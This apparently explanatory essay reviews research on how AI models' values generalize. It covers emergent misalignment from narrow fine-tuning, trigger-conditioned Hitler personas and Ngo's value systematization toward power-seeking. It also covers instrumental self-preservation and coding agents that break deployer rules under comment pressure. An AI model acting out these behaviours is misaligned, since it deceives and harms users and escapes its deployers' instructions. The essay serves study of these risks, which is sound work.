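The maze agents started with random networks, so they had only their earlier goals to build on. A language model starts its later training with a great many concepts it learned from text, such as carelessness, fraud and the lives of historical figures. Earlier training can therefore also affect later learning by supplying the concepts that determine how broadly the model generalizes what it is taught.

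The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2026. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. In it, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with Python code, and the assistant gave an answer with a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the assistant didn't mention them.

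The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as how to make a quick buck. It sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, report that it also told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humans. Models that behaved this way scored only 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

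The most informative results come from two kinds of comparison models, neither of which became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Some learned from secure code written for the same requests. Others learned from the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class about security.

Since the code was identical, the difference must come from the requests. The researchers hypothesised that an assistant who writes vulnerable code for a teacher needs no bad intentions, but one who gives it to a user without saying so looks malicious. If they are right, GPT-4o generalised from what the behaviour implied about the assistant. It could do that only because earlier training had given it some idea of what malicious people are like.

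A dataset from *Weird generalization*, by Betley, Cocola and colleagues (December 2025), shows the role of existing concepts even more clearly. It contains 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Each question also asks for the answer in an unusual format. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on these questions mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When a later question asked for the same format, the model acted as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. In Dubiński and colleagues' runs, it gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers and gave a misaligned answer in 11%.

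Most facts of this kind, such as liking Wagner, are harmless on their own, so someone checking the 90 answers one at a time for harmful content could easily have passed them all. The model had to have learned already who the facts described.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Domingues and colleagues say the cause of emergent misalignment is contested. A popular explanation is that narrow training strengthens a "misaligned persona", a general bad character that the model absorbed from human writing. In support of this, researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that they can strengthen or weaken to make misaligned answers more or less common.

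If different kinds of bad training data give models the same bad character, those models should misbehave in much the same way, but the evidence on this is mixed. Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, whereas models trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend directly harmful things. Domingues and colleagues compared eight models and 13 training datasets on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattering users by agreeing with them. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often had very different profiles. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the variation may be chance.

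Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They think a narrow lesson spreads to whatever the model already treats as similar. To test this, they recorded the internal activity of several open models on two sets of prompts before any harmful training. One set came from harmful training data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. The other was 822 real user prompts that someone could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They measured how far each user prompt lay from the average of the training prompts, then did the harmful training and had another model rate how evil the answers were.

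The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answer was came to −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. For the original models it was −0.07, so the pattern wasn't explained by those prompts already getting bad answers.

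The correlation of −0.73 slightly overstates the support for the theory. Li and colleagues grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes much of the noise in individual answers, and they reported the network layer that gave the best result. The relation did hold across many layers, though. They also found that changing only the format of the training examples, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. This is hard to explain if the model simply infers a bad character from bad content.

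Li and colleagues had a model rate how much freedom each prompt leaves in answering it, from very little ("translate this sentence") to a lot ("write me a poem"). For the datasets of medical, financial and sports advice, prompts that left more freedom tended to lie closer to the training data, where misalignment was worse. For insecure code, there was no strong relation of this kind. They suggest that the advice format may explain the difference. If so, earlier training affects open-ended requests more than other requests only when the training examples had a similarly loose format.

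Another explanation is that further training makes a model forget some of its safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a group of websites where users vote on answers. The answers with the most negative votes made the models broadly misaligned, and so did those with the most positive votes, though less so. Giving the most upvoted answers doesn't make an assistant look malicious, so inferred malice can't fully explain the misalignment.

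Zhang and colleagues also compared the misaligned model with the same model before it was trained to be an assistant. On their two larger sets of questions, both versions tended to do badly on the same questions, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.3. The model's activity on each question before the narrow training also predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in the later scores. Earlier training seems to have influenced which answers went wrong, as it influenced the maze agents' preferences. It wasn't the only influence, because different narrow datasets gave different results on the same model.

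These explanations may be compatible. A model could have something like a bad character that becomes active only on prompts similar to the harmful training data, which would fit the experiments on conditional misalignment quite well.

### Lessons that need a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only make it harder to find. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the others were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. The misalignment had spread well beyond recipes, but it appeared mostly in response to prompts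 related to fishing or the sea.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when the researchers told the model to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when insecure code made up only 20% of the examples.

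Another experiment had two stages, like the mazes. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Only a small effect of the first stage remained. The misalignment almost disappeared on the standard questions. It was about ten times as common with the Python instruction, but still appeared in only 0.41% of answers.

Early values persisted much more strongly in the mazes, possibly because of what the second stage covered. Training in mazes that contain only a red cross does nothing to discourage a liking for blue diamonds, whereas training on thousands of ordinary conversations does discourage misaligned answers in ordinary conversation. The misaligned answers that remain appear in response to requests that look like code, where that training did less to correct them. If this explanation is right, a designer who adds an exploration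 stage should expect an older objective to survive mainly in situations the new stage didn't include. For an open-ended goal, that could be most situations, since exploring leads an agent away from what it has seen.

Dubiński and colleagues also retested the models that had written insecure code for teachers. GPT-4.1 again appeared fine on standard questions, but when the question included a note that the answer was for a class and for legitimate purposes only, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. The innocent explanation had therefore limited the damage in both models, but in GPT-4.1 it had also become a cue for misbehaviour.

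The same happened with inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour, so that the model has less reason to treat it as normal. For the insecure code, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained models behaved much better when no such instruction was given afterwards. But even innocent instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" could bring the misalignment back, though they had no such effect on models trained on secure code.

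The researchers trained models on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given the same instruction again, but rarely or never did without it. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also led them to claim to be Hitler at substantial rates. The wording of the instruction seems to have mattered more than its meaning, though results varied a lot between training runs. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did up to 90% of the time.

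This may depend partly on which model wrote the training examples. In a further test, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, again with an instruction that accounted for them. Repeating the instruction after training led to misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the wrong answers, and 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the latter case, instructions that were merely similar had no effect.

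Nearly all of these experiments taught a model something harmful or false and then counted harmful answers. The secure-code models are an exception, because writing secure code is a security objective that protects users' systems. These models stayed well behaved, but the researchers tested them only for misalignment, so we don't know whether such training would change what a model looks for when asked to explore an unfamiliar codebase.

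### A rule about professional help

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accounts for this possibility in its approach to training. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is.

For example, a model might be trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even in unusual cases where that isn't in the person's interest. It might then conclude "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about the person's needs.

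The rule is meant to protect the user, but the trait would protect the model, and this difference would matter most for open-ended requests. Suppose a user wants to explore why she has felt stuck since changing jobs. A model that cares about her safety might ask about her sleep and finances, and watch for signs of serious trouble. A model that cares about avoiding blame would follow the rule equally well, but it might stick to questions that nobody could fault it for asking and then suggest a therapist.

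Askell and colleagues present this as their "present understanding" and describe no experiment on the rule. Emergent misalignment gives it some support, because it shows that narrow training can have broad effects on a model's behaviour. But serving users flawed code is a much stronger sign of bad character than recommending a therapist too often. The closest evidence probably comes from a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it also made models misaligned, even though nothing in it was harmful. This doesn't show whether an overcautious rule would make a model self-protective, but researchers could test that directly.

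Anthropic's remedy is to explain its rules. Its earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. *Claude's new constitution*, a post about the change, argues that models need to understand why Anthropic wants them to behave in certain ways to apply broad principles in new situations. The results from the teachers' requests for insecure code are somewhat encouraging, because adding a reason to the same behaviour greatly reduced how badly it generalised. They also suggest that, after training a model on an explained rule, developers could repeat parts of the explanation in unrelated conversations to check whether the model's behaviour changes, as GPT-4.1's did when somebody mentioned a class.

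## When one value comes to be treated as a case of another

In the cases so far, an agent's older values competed with a new one, limited it or stopped it from forming, but they could also merge with it. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as instances of simpler values that apply more widely. For example, a survey robot that cared separately about its battery, wheels and cameras might come to care about being in working order, and about the battery only as part of that.

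Ngo thinks this is the most plausible way for very capable AI systems to acquire ambitious goals that conflict with what people want, though he agrees that the idea is very speculative.

### Simplicity and conservatism

Ngo distinguishes between values, goals and strategies. A value is a concept that an agent finds desirable in itself, such as freedom. A goal is an outcome that realises a value, such as a successful career. A strategy is a way of reaching a goal, and an agent usually drops it once it stops being useful. If the survey robot values discovery, its goal might be to see inside the archive, and its strategy might be to fetch the key.

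Ngo acknowledges that real motivations don't divide so neatly. When a reader asked where honesty belonged, he replied that it is a value insofar as people care about it for its own sake, but can also be a strategy. Someone could therefore stop valuing honesty for its own sake and still tell the truth for years because lying hadn't yet become useful.

Ngo models this process on how beliefs change in science. Physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behaviour as examples of traits that help animals pass on their genes. A good theory is simple and fits the data. Values have no data to fit, so Ngo instead requires that the new values preserve the agent's existing values and goals, which he calls conservatism.

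His clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that welfare is what matters. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and arrive at a single value that covers many of them. This value gives clear answers where the intuitions give none, but utilitarians have to accept some conclusions most people reject. A milder example is someone who has many separate worries about harm to nature and comes to think of herself as an environmentalist.

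Ngo doesn't put numbers on the trade-off, but an invented formula shows how it could work:

cost = number of separate values + c × percentage of past choices that would change

The agent adopts whichever set of values has the lowest penalty, and c measures how conservative it is. Suppose the survey robot has three values, and replacing them with one broad value would change 10% of its past choices. Keeping all three has a penalty of 3, and the broad value has a penalty of 1 + 10c, so the robot merges its values if c is below 0.2. Having no values at all would change every past choice, so its penalty is 100c. That is the lowest of the three if c is below about 0.011, as it would be for an agent that cared only about simplicity (c = 0).

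### How training could push both ways

Ngo suggests several sources of conservatism in neural networks. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network in many small steps, so the network's values change slowly by default. Early layers can be harder to change than later ones, which may protect any values they encode. Developers might also want conservatism, because a model whose core motives often shifted would be unreliable. Brown and Young's maze agents kept their early values, which is consistent with this, although nothing in the later training pushed against those values.

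Training can also favour simpler values. Neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency by penalising large weights. Ngo compares value systematization to grokking, in which a network's performance on its training data levels off, but further training makes it dramatically better at handling new examples. The standard explanation is that the network has found a simpler solution that generalises well. Developers might also reward a system for accurately describing its intentions before it acts. That would favour intentions it can state quickly, such as "I'm keeping the building safe", over a list of 12 separate concerns.

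*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which Ngo wrote with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, argues that simplicity can also make a single goal broader. "Follow instructions" may be easier to represent than "follow instructions in English", and InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in French after training to follow them in English. Similarly, "explore" might be easier to represent than "explore office buildings". But the French example supports only part of Ngo's account, because an agent that drops a restriction still has the same number of values.

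Nobody has a good way to measure the pressures toward conservatism and simplicity inside a network. Ngo doubts that the distance a network's weights have moved is a good measure of conservatism, because systematization might preserve most of an agent's goals and still turn some of them from ends into means. Simplicity is no easier to define, since a short value such as "maximise welfare" can require complicated plans. Simplicity also depends on the concepts the agent already uses, so a robot with no concept of power couldn't merge its values into a desire for power.

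Ngo also expects advanced AI systems to care less about simplicity than people do, because human brains have much tighter limits on their size and on how much data they learn from. This weakens his case somewhat, since most of his examples of systematization come from people. Even people don't systematize everything, and he notes that they rarely feel the urge to systematize their taste in food.

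### From curiosity to power

Ngo expects AI systems to start with a mixture of values that earned reward in training. Users generally approve of some of these, such as honesty and obedience. They approve of others, such as curiosity or gaining access to more tools, only in some contexts. They disapprove of a system stockpiling resources for itself, but may reward this by mistake. He thinks the system would behave acceptably at first, because the undesirable values would determine its actions only rarely and in cases that had little bearing on its other values.

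The values might then merge. In the example closest to exploration, a system whose values include curiosity, access to tools or stockpiling ends up with the single value of "gaining power over the world".

Suppose the survey robot likes looking into new rooms, picking up tools and storing spare batteries. Each of these lets it do more than before. If it has a concept for this common feature, it can replace the three values with one. It would then want control of the building's door locks, although locks are not rooms, tools or batteries. It would also lose interest in the theatre costume store, because knowing about costumes gives it no power.

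A conservative robot would have a reason to resist this merger, because much of what satisfies curiosity is useless. The goal of learning as much as possible would preserve its curiosity better, and the tools and batteries could become means to that goal. Ngo suggests that curiosity could turn into a desire for power, but he doesn't argue that this is more likely than any other outcome. Some of his other examples are benign. For instance, a system that values human morality and coordination with other AI systems might come to value benevolence towards other agents. He worries because such changes seem hard to predict or detect.

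A merger could also endanger a value outside it. Suppose the robot has a fourth value, staying out of rooms where people are working. Once the other three merge, this value makes up half of the total complexity, up from a quarter. Ngo suggests that an agent in this position could simplify its values a lot by discarding the odd one out. But in the invented formula, dropping the fourth value saves 1 point whether or not the others have merged, so his argument works only if the pressure towards simplicity increases with a value's share of the remaining complexity.

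Ngo thinks unfamiliar situations might trigger systematization, much as a politician might think seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. An exploring agent seeks out unfamiliar situations, so it may be especially likely to systematize its values.

### When a value narrows

Values can also become simpler by getting narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. He imagines an AI system that values acquiring resources and then gets further training in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing money earns the same reward there as valuing resources in general. If money is also the simpler concept, the broader value may disappear.

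He sees a possible benefit in this. A system might behave well only to get into a better position to pursue some hidden goal. If that goal rarely affected its actions, training might remove it and leave a system that values good behavior for its own sake.

Concretization could also affect exploration. If the survey robot learns to value discovery in general, and then trains in buildings where the only things left to discover are hazards, it may end up valuing the discovery of hazards. It would then resemble a robot that explores in order to be secure. Both would look for a leaking gas valve, but only the robot that explores for security would have a reason to close it.

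### Exploring to be safe, and staying safe to explore

A merger between exploration and security could go in either direction. In both cases below, the security objective protects the robot itself.

The robot might come to treat exploring as one way of being secure. It would look into unknown places because something there could harm it. It would stop once it was safe, even if it had seen only half the building, or if it found an easier way to be safe, such as locking itself in its dock. But it might keep patrolling after it had seen everything, because a boiler it had already checked could start to leak.

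Alternatively, the robot might come to value security only as a means of exploring. It would take care of itself because it couldn't discover anything if it were wrecked, and it would explore more freely once it was safe. When nothing new was left to find, it would have no reason to stay intact and might let its battery run down. If the last unexplored room was sure to destroy it, it would go in, as an ideal knowledge-seeking agent would.

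Strictly speaking, a condition for exploring isn't a special case of exploring. Ngo's definition refers to examples and special cases, but he also counts the case of Westerners who see loyalty and other moral concerns as means of preventing harm. The difference affects predictions about the robot. If its broad value is having knowledge, which includes both gaining and keeping it, the robot still protects itself after it has seen everything, because staying intact preserves the map in its memory.

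| What the robot values | Safe, with half the building unseen | Everything seen, but new hazards possible |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring and security, separately | Explores | Protects itself |
| Security, with exploring as a way to get it | Stops exploring | Protects itself and patrols |
| Exploring, with security as a condition | Explores | Stops protecting itself |
| Having knowledge, with security as a way to keep it | Explores | Protects itself and its map |
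| Power over the building | Explores where it could gain control | Tries to gain more control |

A robot that values exploring and its own security separately behaves much like one that values having knowledge. To tell them apart, an engineer could copy each robot's map to a server. The robot that values knowledge would then have less reason to protect itself, but the one that values its own security would be as careful as before.

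The direction of the merger matters even more if the security objective protects the people in the building. A robot that treats their safety as a condition of exploring will protect them only while that helps it explore, for example because an accident would end the survey. Their safety would no longer matter to it once it had explored the last room, or if nobody would stop the survey after an accident. If the robot instead treated exploring as part of keeping people safe, it would keep protecting them, although it might leave much of the building unmapped.

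### Protecting itself without valuing safety

An explorer can protect itself and gather resources without valuing either for its own sake. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* quotes Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to survive until it delivers the cup. Philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal.

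One way to make this precise is to define the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of possible reward functions. Suppose each room contains a random reward between 0 and 1, and the robot can see all the rewards but has time to visit only one room. With n rooms to choose from, the average of the best reward is:

average best reward = n ÷ (n + 1)

The expected value of the best room the robot can enter is 0.5 if one room is open, and 8/9, or about 0.89, if the robot also has a key to seven more. The key helps in seven cases out of eight, since the best room is equally likely to be any of the eight. A robot that doesn't value keys for their own sake therefore usually has a reason to fetch this one.

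The coffee robot has a reason to survive only until it delivers the coffee. An open-ended goal has no point of completion, so a robot that explores a very large building may have a reason to protect itself and collect batteries for as long as it runs. During that time, it could behave just like a robot that values batteries for their own sake. An engineer could look for a difference by offering both robots a spare battery when there is nothing left to explore, since a robot that only values exploring would have no reason to take it.

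This possibility led a reader of Ngo's post to doubt the curiosity example. The reader found it more plausible that AI systems would seek power as a means, as political movements do for their causes. Ngo asked in reply what the systems' final goals would then be. He thinks they would probably relate to what training rewarded, which would probably include curiosity, tools and resources, and he calls these convergent final goals. This is a reason to think a system might value each of the three for its own sake, but it doesn't explain why they would merge into a desire for power.

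### How a means could become an end

People often keep following a rule after forgetting its purpose. *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018), a blog post, gives food as an example. Someone could choose meals by counting calories and nutrients, but it is simpler to think of some foods as inherently healthy. This can lead to insisting on organic food even when it has no measurable benefit. In another of the post's examples, game theory can explain why a society needs to punish people who break its norms, but most people rely on the idea that wrongdoers deserve punishment.

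An AI system could take a similar shortcut. Suppose the survey robot nearly always needs a full battery in training. It could work out before each trip how much charge it needs, or it could come to value a full battery for its own sake. The second option takes less computation and earns almost the same reward. The robot would then have acquired a new value from an efficiency objective that was only meant to save computation.

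Another reason comes from a rule of thumb in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, that agents are more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. Many real tasks require resources, so training might repeatedly reinforce acquiring them. For example, if a system trained on ten kinds of task, each with a different aim but all requiring money, acquiring money would be linked to reward in all ten, and each aim in only one. The paper compares this to evolution, which gave people a desire for social approval because approval helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

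*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) applies the idea to curiosity. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, and considers the possible goals of Agent-3, an imagined system that can do all the work of a human research engineer. One of its six hypotheses is that Agent-3 would pursue proxies for reward, including means it had come to value for their own sake. It might develop a drive to learn, because learning important things is often useful, and a drive to accumulate resources. Highly repetitive situations are often traps, so it might also come to dislike sameness, much as people get bored.

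An AI system could therefore start exploring as a means to other things, come to value it for its own sake and then, if that value merged into a desire for power, treat exploring as a means again.

The forecast also gives reasons for doubt. The goals developers intend would also earn high reward in training, so it isn't clear why a system would learn a proxy instead. And knowledge and resources are only two of many possible proxies. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that proxies or means of this kind would feature prominently in Agent-3's goals. His colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave 80% and 50%, respectively.

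These are personal judgements, and they don't distinguish means that have become ends from other proxies. The three forecasters were at least as confident, at 80% to 90%, that Agent-3 would have what they call an if-else compromise, pursuing one goal in some circumstances and a different goal in others. For example, a robot might explore until an alarm sounds and then pursue only safety. It could have both values for years without merging them.

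### Whether conflicting values have to merge

Wei Dai, a computer scientist commenting on Ngo's post, asked why an agent should merge its values when it could settle each conflict by following whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people constantly do. Ngo had argued that a very capable mind would probably notice parts of its thinking that don't make sense and correct them, and Dai asked what "don't make sense" meant.

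Always following the stronger feeling can leave a robot stuck. Suppose the survey robot's curiosity is stronger than its fear when it is far from a smoking door, but weaker when it is close. It might move back and forth until its battery died. The robot could solve this problem by giving curiosity and safety fixed weights, which would determine where it stops. It would still have two values, so conflict alone gives it no reason to merge them.

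Ngo has a better argument, which is that the values themselves may be poorly defined. Someone who values honesty may not know whether a misleading truth counts as a lie, and can use a broader value to decide. This applies strongly to exploration. If builders knock down the wall between two offices that the robot has already mapped, the robot has to decide whether the result is a new room, and it can't do so by weighting novelty against safety. If it also values security, "new" could come to mean "possibly dangerous". But the robot could instead use an arbitrary rule about walls, so even here it doesn't have to merge its values.

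Dai also suggested that people may simplify their values because they need to put them into words to reason about them, or because they are competing for status by producing elegant moral theories. He wasn't sure how any of this would apply to AI. Reasoning in words seems the most relevant, since many AI systems now write out their reasoning before they act.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, questioned the human evidence because he doubts that people have a special process for systematizing values. He thinks the brain constantly balances concrete expectations against abstract ones, so a feeling of cold is connected both to a general need to stay warm and to narrower aims about clothing. To him, many people who call themselves strict utilitarians seem to have a somewhat confused verbal part of the mind that conflicts with their other motives and sometimes suppresses them.

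Ngo replied that some people systematize far more than others who are equally intelligent, which a process going on constantly in everyone can't explain. Kulveit thinks some people have more internal conflict than others and so act less coherently, but he often doubts that those who seem to have systematized their values really have. Kulveit's doubt matters for AI systems even if Ngo is right about people. A language model's statement that it cares only about safety may be a neat theory it is repeating about itself, so researchers would need to check whether its choices fit the statement.

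### Translation or replacement

The longest objection came from Thane Ruthenis, who had once held a view much like Ngo's. He asked why an agent that values three things for their own sake would rewrite itself to value a fourth, broader thing just because it is simpler. At most, he argued, the agent would use the broader value as a quick guide and check now and then that doing so still served the original three.

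Ruthenis thinks apparent systematization is mostly translation. People think about the world at several levels, such as individuals, groups and countries, and they need a version of their values for each level. His formula is roughly:

value of a broad description = average value of the detailed situations it could describe

Suppose a robot cares only about the safety of two engineers among the 100 people in a building. It plans for a fire by counting how many people would get out. If k people get out and everyone is equally likely to be among them, the expected number of engineers who escape is 2k/100, so each additional person who escapes raises it by 0.02. The robot would therefore improve the exits for everyone and appear to care about everyone.

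The robot's fire plans would look the same whether it had only translated its values or had replaced its original value with a concern for everyone, but its actions in a real fire could differ. Suppose it can open only one of two doors, with an engineer behind one and 90 strangers behind the other. If it has only translated its values, it saves the engineer, because the strangers are worth nothing to it, but if it has replaced its original value, it saves the 90.

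Ngo agreed that if an agent began with a perfect model of the world, the translated value would remain a means. But he thinks real agents change their understanding of the details when they find a better abstraction. For example, before Darwin, people had a vague notion that animals were well fitted to their surroundings, mixed up with their religious beliefs. Darwin's theory changed what "fitness" meant, so the old notion didn't survive intact.

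Ruthenis imagined an agent that wants a certain gear in a machine to turn once a minute, and argued that learning what the rest of the machine does gives the agent no reason to change that goal. Ngo replied that the gear might repair itself by gradually replacing its atoms, until it was no longer clear which gear the agent cared about. Ngo suggested that it could then be simpler for the agent to value "the gear that moves the piston". Ruthenis answered that an agent in this position would be finding out what it had valued all along.

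Whether an agent changed its values or discovered them may not matter much to someone predicting its behaviour. If the survey robot decides that what it wanted from new rooms was information about threats, it stops visiting harmless ones either way. Ruthenis's other point, which is harder to answer, is that a merger can override the original values only if the agent's preference for simplicity is stronger than its attachment to them. He doubts that it usually is, even in people. He concedes that people sometimes forget why they adopted a broad value and start caring about it for its own sake. Ngo accepts that this is probably part of the explanation, but thinks the need for well-defined values matters more.

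### Looking for evidence

When Ngo wrote his post, he knew of no AI system that had systematized its beliefs as explicitly as scientists do. A reader suggested comparing successive models. An early model might add some pairs of two-digit numbers correctly and a later one all of them, or a model might learn that mammals in general don't lay eggs after knowing it only for particular species. Another comment pointed out that some mammals do lay eggs, which illustrates a risk of systematization, since the simpler belief has lost the exceptions. A later model's better arithmetic also wouldn't show that it had reorganised its beliefs, because it may have learned the general rule from the start.

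The closest case since then may be GPT-4.1's training on a dataset of 90 harmless facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography. The model came to treat the dataset's separate answers as belonging to one person, much like someone suddenly making sense of puzzling clues. But the model already knew about Hitler, and the answers were new training data, whereas Ngo's process reorganises beliefs or values that the agent already holds.

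The evidence suggests that values are more likely to coexist than to merge. Brown and Young could predict most of their maze agents' choices by adding up separate values for colours and shapes. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a little of the earlier misalignment remained after training on ordinary conversations, mostly in response to requests that looked like code. Larger language models tend to have more coherent preferences between outcomes than smaller ones, but this doesn't show that any of their values have merged, because an agent with ten unrelated values can still choose consistently if the weights on those values are fixed.

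A direct test would reward agents separately for entering new rooms, collecting tools and storing batteries. Researchers would then offer them a switch that controls all the doors in a building with no new rooms, tools or batteries left to find. Agents with three separate values would have no reason to want the switch, unless they had learned that switches usually lead to such things. If some agents took the switch even when it meant giving up a new room, a broader value would have outweighed their curiosity. Small maze agents might never do this, because they may have no concept as abstract as power, so the experiment would probably need language models.

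## How a deployed agent's values change the way it follows instructions

A deployed language model carries out instructions with whatever preferences its training has left it. Some of these may be standing values, meaning things the model tends to favour across many tasks, whoever is giving the instructions. Because nobody is adjusting the model by this point, any departure from an instruction must come from a preference it already has, a lack of skill or something it has read during the task.

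The clearest evidence comes from how models respond to explicit rules, which give them much less freedom than an instruction to explore. This evidence is still relevant to exploration because a model that breaks a clear rule to protect something will probably also protect it when its instructions let it choose.

### Rules that go against security or privacy

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested coding agents, which are language models that write and edit software with little supervision. Each agent worked on a small codebase and received 12 requests in random order, each asking it to add something to a particular file. Its system prompt (the instructions a deployer gives a model before any user's request) contained a rule for the whole job. The rule favoured one of two values, and in other runs a mirrored rule favoured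 the other:

| Pair | Rule for the first value | Rule for the second value |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and privacy | Pass on users' records in full | Anonymise every record |
| Convenience and security | Write test passwords into the code | Keep passwords out of the code |
| Efficiency and security | Rely on an earlier login check | Check the login again before each sensitive operation |

The privacy rule protects the people in the records, and the security rules protect computer systems and their users. In half the conditions, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule, ranging from casual suggestions to official warnings. The rule stayed in place throughout. Saebo and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and Grok Code Fast 1 from xAI ten times each in every condition.

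The mirrored rules make it possible to look for a preference:

asymmetry = how often the agent breaks the efficiency rule − how often it breaks the security rule

An agent that forgot its rules, or gave in to any comment, would break both about equally often, so the difference would be close to zero. A large positive difference suggests that the model favours security over efficiency.

When the comments contained arguments for security, GPT-5 mini followed the efficiency rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run by adding login checks, which the rule prohibited. The other two models' behavior barely changed on this pair. One of Grok's ten runs broke its rule on every task, and the rest never did.

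When utility and privacy conflicted, GPT-5 mini passed on full records if nobody argued against it, but almost always anonymised them if comments argued for privacy. Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy under pressure. Both models broke the privacy rule very rarely, if at all. Grok drifted towards utility under pressure, sometimes ignoring the rule to anonymise records and openly telling the user that it was exporting them without anonymising them.

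On the third pair, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 increasingly left the passwords out of the code when the comments called for security, but the opposite comments had little effect on any of the models.

Saebo and colleagues call this pattern asymmetric goal drift. In GPT-5 mini, a security objective completely replaced an efficiency objective that the deployer had spelled out at length. But most of the violations appeared only when the comments were present. A value the agent already holds may have little effect until something in its environment appeals to it, much as emergent misalignment can stay hidden until a question contains a trigger, such as a mention of fishing.

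The comments also make the result harder to interpret. A programmer who reads that lawyers object to a practice might well stop, whatever she thinks of privacy. Alarming warnings are easier to write about leaked data than about slow software, so part of the asymmetry could come from the privacy comments being more persuasive. That can't be the whole explanation, because Grok worked under the same conditions and drifted away from privacy.

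Ten runs per condition is also a small sample. A model with a 26% chance of breaking a rule in any given run would complete ten runs without a violation about 5% of the time. The two models whose behavior barely changed on efficiency and security may therefore be less consistent than they appear.

### Violations that may be mistakes

An agent may break a rule because it lacks the ability to follow it, rather than because it preferred something else. Saebo and colleagues scored the agents in two ways. A program searched the new code for a fixed pattern, such as the setting that turns anonymising on or off. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the rule, the original file and the agent's changes, then classified each case as compliance, a deliberate violation, a failure through lack of ability, or unclear.

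Both methods found that GPT-5 mini drifted from efficiency to security and Grok from privacy to utility. They disagreed about the convenience rule when there was no pressure. The pattern search recorded more violations by GPT-5 mini and Grok as the tasks went on, but the judge didn't find that the agents had planned them.

The way the program counted violations probably explains this. To follow the convenience rule, the agent had to copy a password into each file, and the program counted a missing password as a violation. An agent that had lost track of the rule would therefore get the same score as one that objected to it. The efficiency rule is harder to break by forgetting, because breaking it means writing a check that the rule forbids. But an agent might still do that out of habit, since a lot of ordinary code contains such checks.

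Saebo and colleagues found that the judge was inconsistent in spotting deliberate violations, and they trusted the pattern search more. The judge could also recognise intent only if the agent's work showed it. Otherwise, a deliberate violation could look like a mistake.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) divides goal drift into two kinds, neither of which requires a rival value. In binding drift, the agent still has its goal but loses track of what the goal applies to. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the text the agent is working from. This can happen when an agent's history is compressed to save resources. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes how such compression can cause drift by silently erasing parts of the history. A survey robot that lost the line "and stay out of occupied rooms" in this way might look as if it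 had stopped caring about people.

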